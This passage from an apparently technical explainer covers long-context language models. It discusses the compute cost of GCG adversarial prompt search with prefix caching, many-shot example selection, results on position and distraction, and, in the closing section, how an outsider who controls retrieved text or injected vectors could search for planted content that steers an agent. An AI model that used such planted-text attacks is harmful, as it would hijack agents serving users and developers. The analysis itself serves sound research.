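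Testing the candidates is a bigger problem. For a model with 7 billion parameters, 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per vector, processing a million tokens takes about 2.8 × 10¹⁷ operations. About 95% of these are for attention, which compares each token with all the earlier ones. The chip in the earlier estimates would need 4.6 minutes per prompt. One GCG step with 512 tests would take 39 hours, and 500 steps would take more than two years.

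Prefix caching can avoid much of this work by storing the vectors that later tokens need from each position. Changing a token affects only its own position and later ones, so the vectors stored for earlier positions can be reused. If the searcher changes only the last 20 tokens, the same chip can test 512 candidates in about six seconds once the vectors for the earlier tokens are stored. The tests for 500 steps then take about 46 minutes, not counting the time for the gradients and the target tokens.

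An edit to the first token makes the whole cache useless, and after an edit at a random position, the cache saves only about a third of the attention work on average. This is a good reason to keep most of a long prompt fixed and edit a short segment near the end. If such a search fails, a change elsewhere in the prompt might still work.

The cache also takes up memory. The example model stores two vectors per layer for each token, which comes to about 524 gigabytes for a million tokens at 16 bits per number. Many newer models store less per token. All the candidates can share one copy of the cache, since they begin with the same text.

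Caching also affects the choice of examples. Picking the best 200 examples for each new question changes the whole prompt, so the model has to process all of it again. Golchin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Compute-Optimal Many-Shot In-Context Learning*, put a large fixed block of examples first, then add the 20 examples most similar to the question. If the fixed block has c tokens, the added examples s and the question t, the cost of attention is roughly proportional to

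c(s + t) + (s + t)²

The attention compute for a new prompt of n tokens is proportional to n². With 200 examples of 100 tokens each and a 100-token question, the fixed block reduces this compute by a factor of almost ten.

On four tasks with two Gemini models, this method consistently did better than random selection and at least matched the best of the other methods. Most of the benefit of choosing similar examples comes from the first few, since the later ones are less similar. On a task of sorting questions by type, choosing similar examples stopped helping after 50, while random sets were still improving at 200.

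A black-box searcher pays more to test longer prompts. A full GPT-6 Astra prompt costs about $18, so 1,000 tests cost about $18,000, unless the company charges less for text it has cached.

### Whether models can use the whole window

Researchers can test whether a model can use its whole window by putting the same information at different positions in texts of different lengths. In 2023, Nelson Liu and colleagues did this in *Lost in the Middle* by placing a document that contained the answer to a question among other documents. Models did best when the document with the answer came first or last. When it was in the middle, GPT-3.5 Turbo sometimes did worse than with no documents. By 2024, Google reported that Gemini 1.5 Pro could find a planted fact in a million tokens more than 99% of the time.

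Finding one fact in a long text is easier than combining information from all of it. In *Beyond Many-Shot Translation* (2026), models with windows of up to a million tokens translated into languages with little training data. Their translations improved with more examples in the prompt, but the gains leveled off between about 16,000 and 65,000 tokens, and the translations sometimes got worse when the prompt nearly filled the window. The paper suggests that the model's attention is spread too thinly over the examples.

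A position in the context is useful to a search only if changing its token can bring the output closer to the chosen one. A model may be able to find a date on page 900 of a long document and still perform no better when given another 900 pages of examples.

### When a long prompt drowns out the question

Yu and colleagues prove that a long enough prompt can make the question after it almost irrelevant. They consider two questions of the same length that end in the same token, such as a question mark. For any transformer and any answer longer than the questions, there is a prompt length beyond which the loss of that answer is almost the same after either question. If such a prompt produces that answer to one question, it is therefore almost as likely to produce it for the other.

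The reason is again attention's averaging, since the few tokens that differ between the questions make up a smaller share of a longer text. For a prompt of P tokens, a question of q tokens and an answer of m tokens, the difference in loss is at most

(2C/P) × [q + (q + 1) + … + (q + m)]

where C depends only on the transformer. With a million-token prompt, a 20-token question and a 100-token answer, this comes to 0.014 × C. If C were 1, the probability of the answer could differ by only about 1.4% between the two questions.

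This makes it easier to produce one fixed output whatever the user asks, because a prompt that works for one question also works for others. But it's a serious problem for anyone who wants different answers to different questions. Suppose N questions have the same length and the same last token, but each has a different answer. If the model assigns the same probabilities to answers whichever question it gets, the probabilities of the N correct answers add up to at most one, so the average loss is at least ln N. For 90 questions, this minimum is about 4.5, reached when each correct answer has a probability of one in 90.

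We can conclude little about real context windows from the theorem, because C can be enormous. The proof's formula for C includes a factor of e^(4S), where S is an upper limit on the model's attention scores. If S is 20, this factor exceeds 10³⁴ for a single layer, so the bound is useless for a prompt of a million tokens. As with the earlier result on short prompts, a model can still give a few important tokens far more weight than all the others.

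Yu and colleagues also tested long prompts on 90 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. They condensed the solution to each problem into a hint about a tenth as long. Each model tried every problem with no hint, with that problem's hint, and with all 90 hints at once. The table shows how many problems each model solved on the first attempt.

| Model | No hint | The right hint | All 90 hints |
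|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 12 | 42 | 30 |
| Qwen 14B | 19 | 72 | 61 |
| Llama 70B | 30 | 75 | 59 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 59 | 84 | 77 |

The models did worse with all the hints than with only the right one, sometimes because they followed a hint for another problem. But they still did much better than with no hints, so they were using the question to choose among the hints. This looks like ordinary distraction, far from the extreme case in the theorem.

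Yu and colleagues recommend keeping the length of the prompt roughly proportional to the length of the answer. They prove that such prompts can avoid the problem, but their proof covers only a specially built transformer. The rule seems too strict for everyday use, since people often give a model a long report and ask for a one-line answer.

### When an outsider controls part of the context

When an AI agent reads web pages and emails, its context comes from several people. The developer writes the instructions, the user asks a question, and search engines and other tools add text that strangers may have written. Someone who controls 500 tokens of a million-token context can choose from about 10^2,650 sequences, but usually can't see or change the rest of the context.

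The outsider's problem is then like finding one prompt that works for many queries. The surrounding text changes from user to user, so the inserted text has to work in most of the contexts where it might appear. The outsider can test it on a sample of likely contexts, but each one adds computation to the search. In Fort's formula for altered vectors, making the same change work in twice as many contexts halves the length of the output it can control.

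The text also has to reach the model intact. A retrieval system usually selects passages that seem relevant to the user's question, and it may split long documents into pieces. A string that would work if typed into the prompt may therefore never reach the model, or reach it only in part. Distance from the answer may be less of an obstacle, since control fell only slowly with distance in Fort's experiments.

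Fort points out that some systems convert retrieved documents or images into vectors, rather than tokens, and insert the vectors among the model's internal states. An outsider who controls these vectors can search as freely as with a soft prompt.

Training models to use long contexts may also make them easier to mislead. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) compares models trained on simple operations on bits, where the number of examples in each training prompt differed between models. When all the models received the same 128 examples, those trained with more examples depended more on the context, whether it supported the right answer or conflicted with it. The experiment didn't involve an attacker, so it's only indirect evidence about planted text.
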